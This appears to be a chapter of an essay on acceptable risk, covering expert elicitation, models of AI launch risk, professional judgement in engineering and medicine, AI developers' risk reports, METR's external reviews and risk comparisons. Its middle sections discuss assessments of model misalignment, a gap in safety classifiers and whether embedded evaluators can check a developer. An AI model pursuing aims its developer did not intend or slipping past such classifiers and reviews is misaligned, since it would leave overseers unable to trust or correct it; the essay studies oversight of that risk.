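They first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task from a standard hacking test. Nine security experts answered for one scenario, an attack that locks a smaller company's files for ransom. Each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

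In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available at the time increased the expected damage. But the experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, especially for harder tasks. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five imaginary experts. In the ransom scenario, however, this method had produced a lower damage estimate than the human experts gave, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that specialists could pinpoint their disagreements.

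Cybercrime is a favourable case for estimating risk because companies and police have recorded so many attacks. Even so, Jackson and colleagues warn that security firms may exaggerate threats to sell their products, and that there is no standard method for turning a model's test score into a probability. An analyst can check a network that predicts phishing against the next year's attacks, but can't check one that predicts extinction this way. Jackson and colleagues add that even with a precise estimate, society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

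### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everybody who might have been born later. Bostrom leaves these people out of the timing analysis, and including them could reverse its conclusion. A ten-year delay greatly harms existing people, because many of them will die waiting, but people born centuries from now would lose little by it and would gain their whole lives if it prevented extinction. Bostrom notes that, once future people count, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

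Jones's first model includes future births, and the effect of discounting the future less depends on whether AI lowers the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting less reduces the largest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves the death rate. When the death rate falls and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows faster for ever, and the model counts every additional life as a benefit. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and concedes that many people would disagree. Giving extinction extra weight would lower the acceptable risk.

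Shulman and Thornley reply that governments need not settle how much future people matter, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's spending paper supports them, since it gives no weight to future generations, and including them would only increase the justified spending. This is a good answer on spending, but it does not help with the decision to launch, where the interests of present and future people can conflict. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who wanted to survive should accept a higher risk.

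### People who never agreed

The models also average over people who would choose differently. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life but has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. If launching it raises average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42, it is worth launching by Bostrom's first test. But the launch would lower the life expectancy of someone with 60 years left to 56, and raise that of someone with five years left to 17.5, so it fails Fischhoff's test that a technology should be worthwhile for each person. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

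Bostrom replies to those who object to imposing such a risk that the alternative is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats not building as free of risk, but it does not fully answer Hansson, who thinks it matters who exposes whom to a risk. A developer that launches a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, whereas one that holds back leaves them with the illnesses they already had. However, the right Hansson proposes, not to be exposed to risk, is not absolute. Safer versions of the technology also reduce the conflict, because the young gain too when the risk is low enough. In this example, everyone with 60 years left or less would benefit if the risk were below 25 per cent.

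### Guessed inputs

The curvature of utility is as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. Economists estimate it from ordinary choices about money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another study of growth and extinction, warns that models like these use one number to describe both how people spread their spending over time and how much existential risk humanity will accept. Nobody has shown that the same number fits both. In Jones's main case, raising the curvature γ from 2 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent. No experiment on savings or insurance can establish which figure is right for extinction.

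Jones says that the aim was to learn which assumptions matter, not to produce an exact answer. The models achieve that aim. They show, for a wide range of inputs, that longer lives can justify far more risk than greater wealth, and that launching a system can be a mistake even when it is better than never building it. A developer that cited 4.9 per cent as the acceptable risk of extinction would be relying on precision the model does not have, and would also have to explain why it had compared building only with never building.

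## Leaving the decision to professional judgment

Most decisions about safety involve no formal analysis. An engineer choosing the thickness of a boiler's wall and a surgeon deciding whether a patient is strong enough for an operation both rely on training, experience and the habits of their profession. Fischhoff and colleagues treated such judgment as a method in its own right. They pointed out that professionals do weigh costs, benefits and risks, but mostly in their heads, and often cannot explain how they weighed them.

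### From habit to written code

American boiler makers of the nineteenth century followed their own rules, and their boilers often exploded. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state issued boiler rules two years later, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code for the whole country. Most American states have since made it law, and the NRC requires reactor builders to follow parts of it.

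Much of the code depends on a safety factor, which is how many times stronger than its working load a part has to be. For a plain cylindrical boiler, ignoring welds and corrosion:

wall thickness = safety factor × pressure × radius / strength of the steel

With a safety factor of 5, the early requirement, a boiler with a radius of one metre that runs at about ten times atmospheric pressure and is made of ordinary steel with a strength of 420 megapascals needs a wall about 12 mm thick. During the Second World War the ASME committee allowed a factor of 4 to save steel, which reduces the wall to 9.5 mm, and it later made the change permanent. In 1999 the factor fell to 3.5 for many vessels, which reduces the wall to 8.3 mm.

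Each of these factors is a decision about acceptable risk, even though it is neither a probability of explosion nor derived from one. In wartime, the engineers accepted a thinner margin because the steel had become more valuable elsewhere.

Fischhoff and colleagues distinguish four types of professional standard:

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Whose interests come first | American engineers must "hold paramount" the safety of the public |
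| Quality | How carefully people work | Only a welder who has passed a test may join a boiler's plates |
| Technical | The design | The boiler's wall must have a certain thickness |
| Performance | The result | A car may leak only a little fuel after a crash at 30 miles an hour |

An inspector can check compliance with a technical standard by simple measurement, but the standard limits engineers to the design its writers had in mind. A performance standard lets engineers look for a cheaper or safer design, provided that somebody can test the result. Crash-testing a few cars is easy, but testing a dam to failure is much harder. The ethical standard gives the least guidance of the four, although it sounds the strongest, because an engineer who puts public safety first still has to decide how thick to make the wall.

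### What experts do well

Fischhoff and colleagues thought one of the best reasons to rely on professionals was their ability to come up with new options. An outside analyst can compare plant designs K and L, but an engineer who works with the machinery every day can think of a design M that the analyst would not have listed.

Professionals can also decide quickly. The engineers at the cracked dam had one night, and a doctor in an emergency room may have a minute. Professionals also learn from failures when failures are frequent enough. The ASME committee keeps revising its code based on what has happened to boilers built under earlier editions, so a young engineer who follows the code benefits from accidents that happened before she was born. Professional judgment works best for small changes to a familiar technology.

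### The client's problem

Professionals usually work for clients, who decide what to ask them. A company that hires an engineer to design a dam wants a safe one at a reasonable price and has not asked whether the valley needs a dam.

The client's interests can also determine whether anyone acts on the professional's answer. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The loss of pressure buckled the cabin floor and damaged the control cables that ran through it, but the pilots managed to land. Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage for the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, warned his managers in a memorandum that more doors would come open and that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft. The managers did not dispute the engineering, but they worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes, and they did not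 pass the warning on. In March 1974 the same failure brought down a Turkish DC-10 outside Paris and killed 346 people.

Applegate's judgement was excellent, but it did no good because it stayed inside the company, where the people who would fly in DC-10s couldn't read it. Even without a conflict of interest, outsiders have trouble checking a professional's reasons. Someone who thinks a formal analysis values life too low can change that value and recalculate, but a safety factor of 4 has no such input.

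Some of those hidden reasons are about values, and technical training gives no special authority on values. In the 1970s surgeons generally recommended removing an operable lung tumour, because more patients were alive five years after surgery than after radiation, although some died in the operation. In *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (1978), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 14 patients to choose between gambles with different lengths of life, and worked out from the answers how much each patient valued the next few years compared with later ones. Several cared so much about the near future that radiation suited them better. The surgeons had the survival rates right, but they had assumed that everyone would accept a risk of dying in the operation for a better chance of being alive in five years.

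### How well experts know what they know

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Regulators who rely on experts need them to be well calibrated almost as much as they need them to be right, because an overconfident expert will leave too small a margin for error.

Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke tested seven internationally known geotechnical engineers in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976). The engineers received data on the soft clay under an embankment in Massachusetts and predicted how much more earth could be added before the embankment collapsed. Each also gave a range with a 50 per cent chance of including the true figure. Builders then added earth until the embankment failed. None of the seven ranges included the true figure, though three or four should have if the engineers were well calibrated.

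If the engineers' errors had been independent, well-calibrated experts would do this badly only once in 128 tries. But the errors were not fully independent, because the engineers were all judging the same clay and might have been misled by the same oddity in it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about engineers in general than it looks. It still suggests that consulting several experts about one dam may not protect a regulator from error, since the experts could all make the same mistake.

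Doctors have also judged probabilities badly. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead followed 1,531 patients with coughs in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981). Of the patients whom the doctors thought nearly 90 per cent likely to have pneumonia, only about 20 per cent had it. Some of the overestimate may be caution, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. If so, the doctors were mixing a value judgment into what they presented as a probability.

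American weather forecasters, by contrast, are very well calibrated. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that when forecasters gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 30 per cent of the time. Forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the next day whether it rained. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, similarly concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust when the subject is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with good feedback.

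Position in an organisation matters as well. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman remarked, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as much:

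| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure on a flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 |

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or 1 in 68. If the managers had been right about the risk, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

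NASA did have feedback from earlier flights, on which hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. A seal of this kind later failed on Challenger. On one earlier flight the gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Experts can repeat a task many times and still learn the wrong lesson if they count every near-failure as a success.

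### Judgement inside AI companies

Frontier developers ultimately use professional judgement to decide whether to release a model. Employees test the model and write an assessment, and senior people decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, its co-founder Sam McCandlish.

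Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is a long written record of such judgements. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model has aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judges that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also includes a review of this assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

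Readers can interpret such words very differently. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" to mean 70 per cent, and so put the chance of an unmitigated problem at 0.3 per cent. Another who takes them to mean 10 and 50 per cent would put it at 5 per cent. The writers may not agree either. In 1951 American intelligence analysts jointly described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked each of them what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

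The ratings do change with the evidence. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the full 186-page report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its view of known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. This is useful professional learning, although it took a long time.

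### Practice without accidents

AI companies release models every few months, so their staff get plenty of practice at assessing them. But each new model can do things the previous one could not, and tests become less useful as models improve, which makes it harder to learn from that practice. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for the risks of automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than before, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

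Professionals have had no catastrophes to learn from, which makes their judgments of catastrophic risk hard to calibrate. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, a run of 50 releases without one would still happen 36 per cent of the time. A clean record of that length is therefore not enough to tell a negligible risk from one that most people would find alarming.

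Staff do get feedback on narrower predictions, and it has sometimes been unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in the autumn was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3. A company could learn something about its experts' calibration from a few forecasts like this every year, if the experts wrote the numbers down beforehand.

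There is also no settled code for AI. ASME's committees include inspectors, insurers and users as well as manufacturers, and no boiler maker can change the required thickness by itself. Anthropic wrote both its assessment and the policy it was assessing itself against. Its August report lists changes to that policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold may be the right response to new knowledge, and early boiler codes changed too. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned something or because it was about to reach the old one.

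### METR's review

One remedy is to have other experts look at the same evidence. METR, the nonprofit that compared the developers' safety frameworks, did this with Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

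METR had much better access for the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what it found. Anthropic wrote in the public version of the report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

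The published wording accurately reported the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. That mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that in November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that, from her reading of the evidence and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. On 10 November the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

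METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as the review. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A combined score from many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed could give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run.

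This is a better way to report a judgement than a single word such as "low", because readers can see how wide the range is and which assumptions move it. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. As Brinsa recounts, McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public therefore depends somewhat less on Anthropic's experts but now also depends on METR's.

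### What assessors may see and publish

Outside assessors have worked under very different terms. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, along with a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

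Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could redact or veto their review. It redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For the study of acceleration, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. That right is important because readers who know where material is missing will put less trust in the related conclusions.

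In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began embedding assessors in the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

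An assessor working inside the company might have found the classifier gap sooner, or heard about a memorandum like Applegate's. People disagree about whether such an assessor would be independent enough to act on it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

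Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that money is only part of the problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

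Gyges is right that the comparison with banks fails on authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order changes. But the conclusion that METR is no meaningful check is too strong, because METR has twice publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its own research. METR can embarrass the company and inform a regulator with legal powers, but it cannot stop a release.

Even a fully independent reviewer could not settle the whole decision. METR can judge whether Anthropic has estimated a risk correctly, but it has no better claim than Anthropic to decide how much risk the public should bear. Its reviews also start from the company's own question of how dangerous certain existing models are. Like the engineer hired to design the dam, METR was not asked to compare those models with a slower schedule, or with not building their successors.

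### Disagreement among insiders

People in the AI industry disagree publicly about how large the risk is. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01 per cent, less likely than an asteroid doing so. Amodei's estimate covers a broader outcome, since things could go very badly without human extinction, but that hardly explains a gap of more than 2,000 to 1. A regulator who defers to professional judgement still has to decide which experts to rely on when those with similar training disagree this much.

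In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) interprets the letter as claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. A month later, Anthropic rated the risk from its current models' automated research as low.

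Both could be right, because the letter is about where the research is heading and Anthropic was rating models it already had. An engineer can likewise be confident in this year's boiler and worried about plans to double the pressure every few months. But then a low rating for current models is little help in deciding whether to keep building more capable ones at the same speed, and the employees wanted governments to be able to influence that decision.

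## Standards drawn from past practice, risk comparisons and nature

When experts disagree as widely as Amodei and LeCun do, a regulator may prefer to look at the risks people already live with. If drivers, miners and patients have tolerated a certain level of danger for decades, the regulator can hold a new technology to that level. Fischhoff and colleagues called this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

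Supporters of standards based on past practice argue that people have struck a fair balance between risk and benefit through long experience. When cars killed too many people, some buyers turned to safer models, and legislators required seat belts. Supporters say the risk that remains after decades of such corrections reflects more knowledge, and the interests of more people, than any analyst could collect. The regulator doesn't have to put a price on a life or a landscape, because people have already weighed such things in their own decisions.

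Bootstrapping is also meant to make standards consistent, which the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson wanted from environmental regulators. In *Regulating Environmental Hazards*, he points out that even a car moving at one mile an hour can kill someone by pinning them to a wall. No speed above zero is absolutely safe, and people accept some danger to travel faster. A regulator who accepts this trade-off would need a good reason to be far stricter about a chemical in drinking water.

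### Tables of everyday risks

In 1979 Wilson published a list of activities that each, by his estimates, raise a person's chance of death by one in a million. They include smoking 1.4 cigarettes, spending six minutes in a canoe, living for two months in a brick or stone building, which gives off a little radiation, and eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter, which can contain a carcinogen produced by mould. In the same year Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee, in *A Catalog of Risks*, converted risks into lost life expectancy:

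days lost = chance of death × days the victim would otherwise have had left

A one-in-a-million chance of death shortens life expectancy by about 21 minutes for someone with 40 years left. Cohen and Lee estimate that car accidents shorten the average life by 207 days and coffee by six. If nuclear power supplied all American electricity, reactor accidents would shorten the average life by 0.02 days by the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, or by two days by that of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry. Even this hundredfold disagreement looks unimportant next to the 207 days lost to car accidents.

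Some of the figures can mislead. Cohen and Lee's largest loss of life expectancy, 3,500 days, is for being an unmarried man, but men in poor health may be less likely to marry, so marrying would not necessarily add 3,500 days to a man's life. The reactor figures convert a small chance of a disaster into an average loss of a few minutes or days per person, which obscures the possibility of a disaster, the feature of reactors that worries people most.

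Averages can also hide large differences between people. In NZ Skeptics' *Risky Business* (1998), the geographer John Adams discusses a table that puts the typical risk of death on the road at 1 in 8,000, which is the number of deaths divided by the population. A young man is 100 times more likely to die on the road than a middle-aged woman. Driving at 3 am on a Sunday is 134 times as dangerous as driving at 10 am, a personality disorder multiplies the risk by 10, and being far over the alcohol limit multiplies it by 20. Adams multiplied these factors to get a difference of 2.7 million times between the most and least dangerous drivers. That figure is too high because many of the people driving at 3 am are young men who have been drinking, so the same danger is counted more than once. But even a factor of 100 makes "as safe as driving" a vague standard.

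### Markets, rulings and background radiation

Chauncey Starr inferred a standard for acceptable risk from what people do, a method he called revealed preferences. He estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. But Fischhoff found that people disagree about which activities are voluntary, and suggested that flying may be a free choice for a holidaymaker but not for someone whose job requires it.

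A regulator can also derive a standard from past official decisions. Whenever an agency licenses a plant or declines to ban a chemical, it implicitly accepts the risk. In 1976 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association for the nuclear industry, proposed a standard based on the risks implied by past rulings. Such a standard improves on Wilson's list in one way, because officials at least considered the risks they allowed, whereas nobody ever decided what number of canoeing deaths was acceptable. But past rulings conflict. A country that spends 35 times as much to prevent a death from radiation as to prevent one on the roads has two implied standards, and a regulator cannot tell from its records which one is mistaken.

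Natural conditions seem to provide a standard that does not depend on people having chosen well. Everyone receives some radiation from rocks and from space. Americans in the 1970s received very roughly 100 millirads (a unit of absorbed dose) a year, and the amount varied with altitude and geology. Howard Adler, a radiation biologist, suggested allowing nuclear power to add about 20 millirads a year, the standard deviation of this background, a measure of how far doses typically lie from the average. People move between towns whose background levels differ by that much without thinking about it.

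An addition of this size would be hard to distinguish from natural variation, but it could still do harm. Radiation protection usually assumes that the number of cancers rises in proportion to the dose. If so, adding 20 millirads to the natural 100 would cause a fifth as many cancers as natural radiation does. Nobody could identify the victims, because their cancers would look like all the others. Radiation that people cannot avoid is also a poor guide to how much more they should accept from a company that could install a filter to reduce it.

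### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

People put up with many risks that they would not call acceptable. According to Fischhoff, people might ignore a large hazard because they need it and have no substitute, or only a riskier one, or because they think nobody has the power to do anything about it. Workers who handled asbestos before anyone told them about cancer did not know there was a risk to accept. A regulator who bases a standard on such people's death rates mistakes their ignorance or lack of choice for approval.

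Even well-informed past choices were limited to the options available at the time. Suppose a regulator once approved plant design L, with four expected deaths, because the only alternative was the expensive design K. If that ruling becomes the standard, the next company can build another L even though the cheaper and safer design M is now available. Copying the old approval would be a mistake even if it was right when it was made. Schaerlaekens points out more generally that bootstrapping carries over the old verdict without the alternatives that justified it, and so favours whatever already exists.

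Schaerlaekens, who works on land-use safety for the government of Flanders, also describes cases in which officials and researchers applied one technology's risk criterion to another. In the Netherlands, researchers assumed that the limit on societal risk for plants handling dangerous chemicals should also apply to Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, and found that the airport exceeded it. They were surprised when the government refused to apply the limit because of the airport's economic importance. Flemish authorities have applied their own criterion for chemical plants to filling stations and wind turbines, which differ from such plants in size, purpose and available alternatives.

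Yet Schaerlaekens thinks it may be sensible for officials to use one criterion for all companies that handle large quantities of dangerous substances, rather than start from nothing each time, just as racing drivers must obey the same speed limit as everybody else. This is the best use of bootstrapping. Two similar chemical works probably have similar benefits and alternatives, so a careful decision about the first is good evidence about the second. The evidence weakens as the technologies become less alike, as with peanut butter and a reactor.

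### Dividing hazards and adding them up

To compare a hazard with a standard, somebody has to decide where the hazard begins and ends. Suppose that a regulator, impressed by Wilson's list, lets any hazard add up to one in a million a year to a neighbour's chance of death. A chemical company assesses the five parts of its works separately:

| Part of the works | Added yearly chance of death, per million |
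|---|---|
| Storage tanks | 0.9 |
| Reaction vessels | 0.8 |
| Pipelines | 0.7 |
| Railway sidings | 0.9 |
| Waste pond | 0.7 |
| Whole works | 4.0 |

Each part of the chemical works meets the limit, but the works as a whole exceeds it fourfold. If the regulator treats the works as one hazard, as HSE does with large industrial sites, the company could build five smaller works around the same town. The regulator could then count all the chemical works in the region together, but a well-run plant might fail because of its neighbours. The past practice from which the limit came gives the regulator no basis for deciding what to count as one hazard.

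The same problem arises when a regulator borrows a limit from a much larger kind of site. Suppose each site is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten or more people. A single refinery at the limit would average one such accident every 10,000 years. A country with 2,000 filling stations, each with only a tenth of the permitted risk, would average one every 50 years. An airport has the opposite problem. It may fail a limit that each of its flights would easily pass, because it concentrates so many flights in one place.

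A risk can also be split by time. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, puts the chance of dying on any one car trip at about 1 in 4 million, which seems too small to justify the trouble of wearing a seat belt. But Paul Slovic points out in the article that people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, which together give a lifetime risk of 1 in 80. The article also reports that about 1 person in 140 dies in a car accident, so at least one of its figures is rough, but either lifetime risk is thousands of times larger than the risk of a single trip.

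Small additions from different sources accumulate as well. If five industries each added Adler's 20 millirads, people would receive 100 millirads a year from industry, as much as they received from nature, even though each industry had stayed within the natural variation. A standard set as a share of the existing risk can be worse still, because each addition raises the next allowance. If every new technology may add 10 per cent to the risk people currently face, the total more than doubles after eight technologies. Risk accumulates far more slowly under the NRC's 0.1 per cent rule, but that rule also sets no limit on how many hazards can receive the same allowance.

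A regulator can solve both problems by setting the total first and then dividing it among the sources. But somebody has to decide how large the total should be and which industries deserve a share, and those decisions require comparing the industries' benefits and alternatives after all.

### Whether comparisons inform or persuade

A table of risks may be a poor way to set a standard and still help people to understand an unfamiliar number. Few people have a feeling for a risk of 0.23 in a million. In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for the Chemical Manufacturers Association to help plant managers talk to their neighbours. Its chapter on the subject, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, ranks comparisons by how likely neighbours are to accept them as relevant and honest:

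| Rank | What the manager compares the risk with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, an official standard or another estimate | Emissions before and after new equipment |
| 2 | The risk of an alternative, or the same risk elsewhere | Burning waste or burying it |
| 3 | Peak risk, or the total risk of the same illness | The plant's share of local lung cancer |
| 4 | Costs, benefits or another cause of the same illness | Natural radon gas |
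| 5 | An unrelated risk | Driving to the public meeting |

The manual warns that the last kind of comparison will almost certainly cause outrage unless people already trust the speaker. Such a comparison seems to imply that anyone who drives or smokes has given up the right to object to the plant. For comparisons between alternatives, the manual tells managers not to leave out options with a lower risk than their own.

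The manual's ranking of risk comparisons came from experience, and it did badly when researchers tested it. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people to judge 14 statements that the manual had given as examples. They found no correlation with the manual's ranking, and people rated even the unrelated comparisons fairly well. Critics replied that the setting was too friendly, because people were asked to advise a plant manager in a calm situation. In *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, Johnson (2003) therefore added a version in which residents of the reader's own town were in conflict with the factory. The ranking failed again, and people on average rated every kind of comparison positively.

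Covello, Sandman and Slovic's warning against comparing unrelated risks may still hold for a crowded, angry meeting, which is hard to reproduce with a questionnaire. People in Johnson's focus groups did object to such comparisons. Sandman conceded in his introduction to the manual's online edition, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (2001), that research had not supported all of its conclusions, but he stood by its advice about the worst comparisons.

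Other experiments tested whether comparisons change people's minds. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, had 117 people act as jurors in a case about asbestos in a school. All learned that three years at the school added 0.23 in a million to a pupil's lifetime risk of death. One group also saw a table listing lifetime risks of 11 in a million for eating peanut butter every day and 88,000 in a million for smoking a pack a day for 20 years. A third group saw the table and then read an attack on it by an expert for the other side.

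Without the table, 54 per cent of the jurors found the asbestos company guilty of exposing people to unreasonable risk. The figure was 30 per cent with the table, and 52 per cent with both the table and the expert's attack. The jurors' ratings of the risk fell and recovered similarly. The expert argued that accepting one risk does not make a smaller one acceptable, and that even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit or if a safer alternative would do as well. This is close to Fischhoff and colleagues' argument, and the jurors seem to have found it convincing. But the expert also questioned the asbestos measurements and pointed out that children have no choice about school, so the experiment does not show which of these arguments influenced the jurors.

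Johnson repeated the experiment with older participants and found similar but smaller changes. When the company's expert answered the likely criticisms in advance, the attack had less effect or none. In another of Johnson's experiments, comparisons raised people's opinion of a factory's benefits but did not significantly change their view of its risks. These results suggest that the comparisons persuaded people more than they informed them, since a table of death rates does not describe the factory's benefits.

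Risk comparisons can shift behaviour slightly in the direction their authors want. Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, described a hypothetical vaccine to 8,998 people in Britain and the United States. Comparing its risk of serious blood clots with the risk of dying in a road accident raised the share willing to take it by 2.4 percentage points. Adding the words "very low risk" raised it by 3.0 points. It is hard to say whether these extra people were better informed. The comparison with road deaths helps readers picture a small risk, but someone deciding about a vaccine needs to compare its risk with the risk of going without it.

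People in Johnson's focus groups found risk comparisons most useful when they were between options. They were uneasy about comparisons that defended a company's decisions, which they could not control, but they asked for comparisons that would help with their own decisions, such as one between tap water and bottled water. They also wanted comparisons between ways of generating energy.

### Benchmarks from aviation and nuclear power

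A new technology has no past practice to set a standard, so people look to older industries. Standards are hard to carry over even within a single industry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) warns that experience with large water-cooled reactors may have limited relevance to the new designs that companies now want to license. AI is much further from any precedent than these reactors are, yet people who propose limits for it often borrow figures from aviation and nuclear power.

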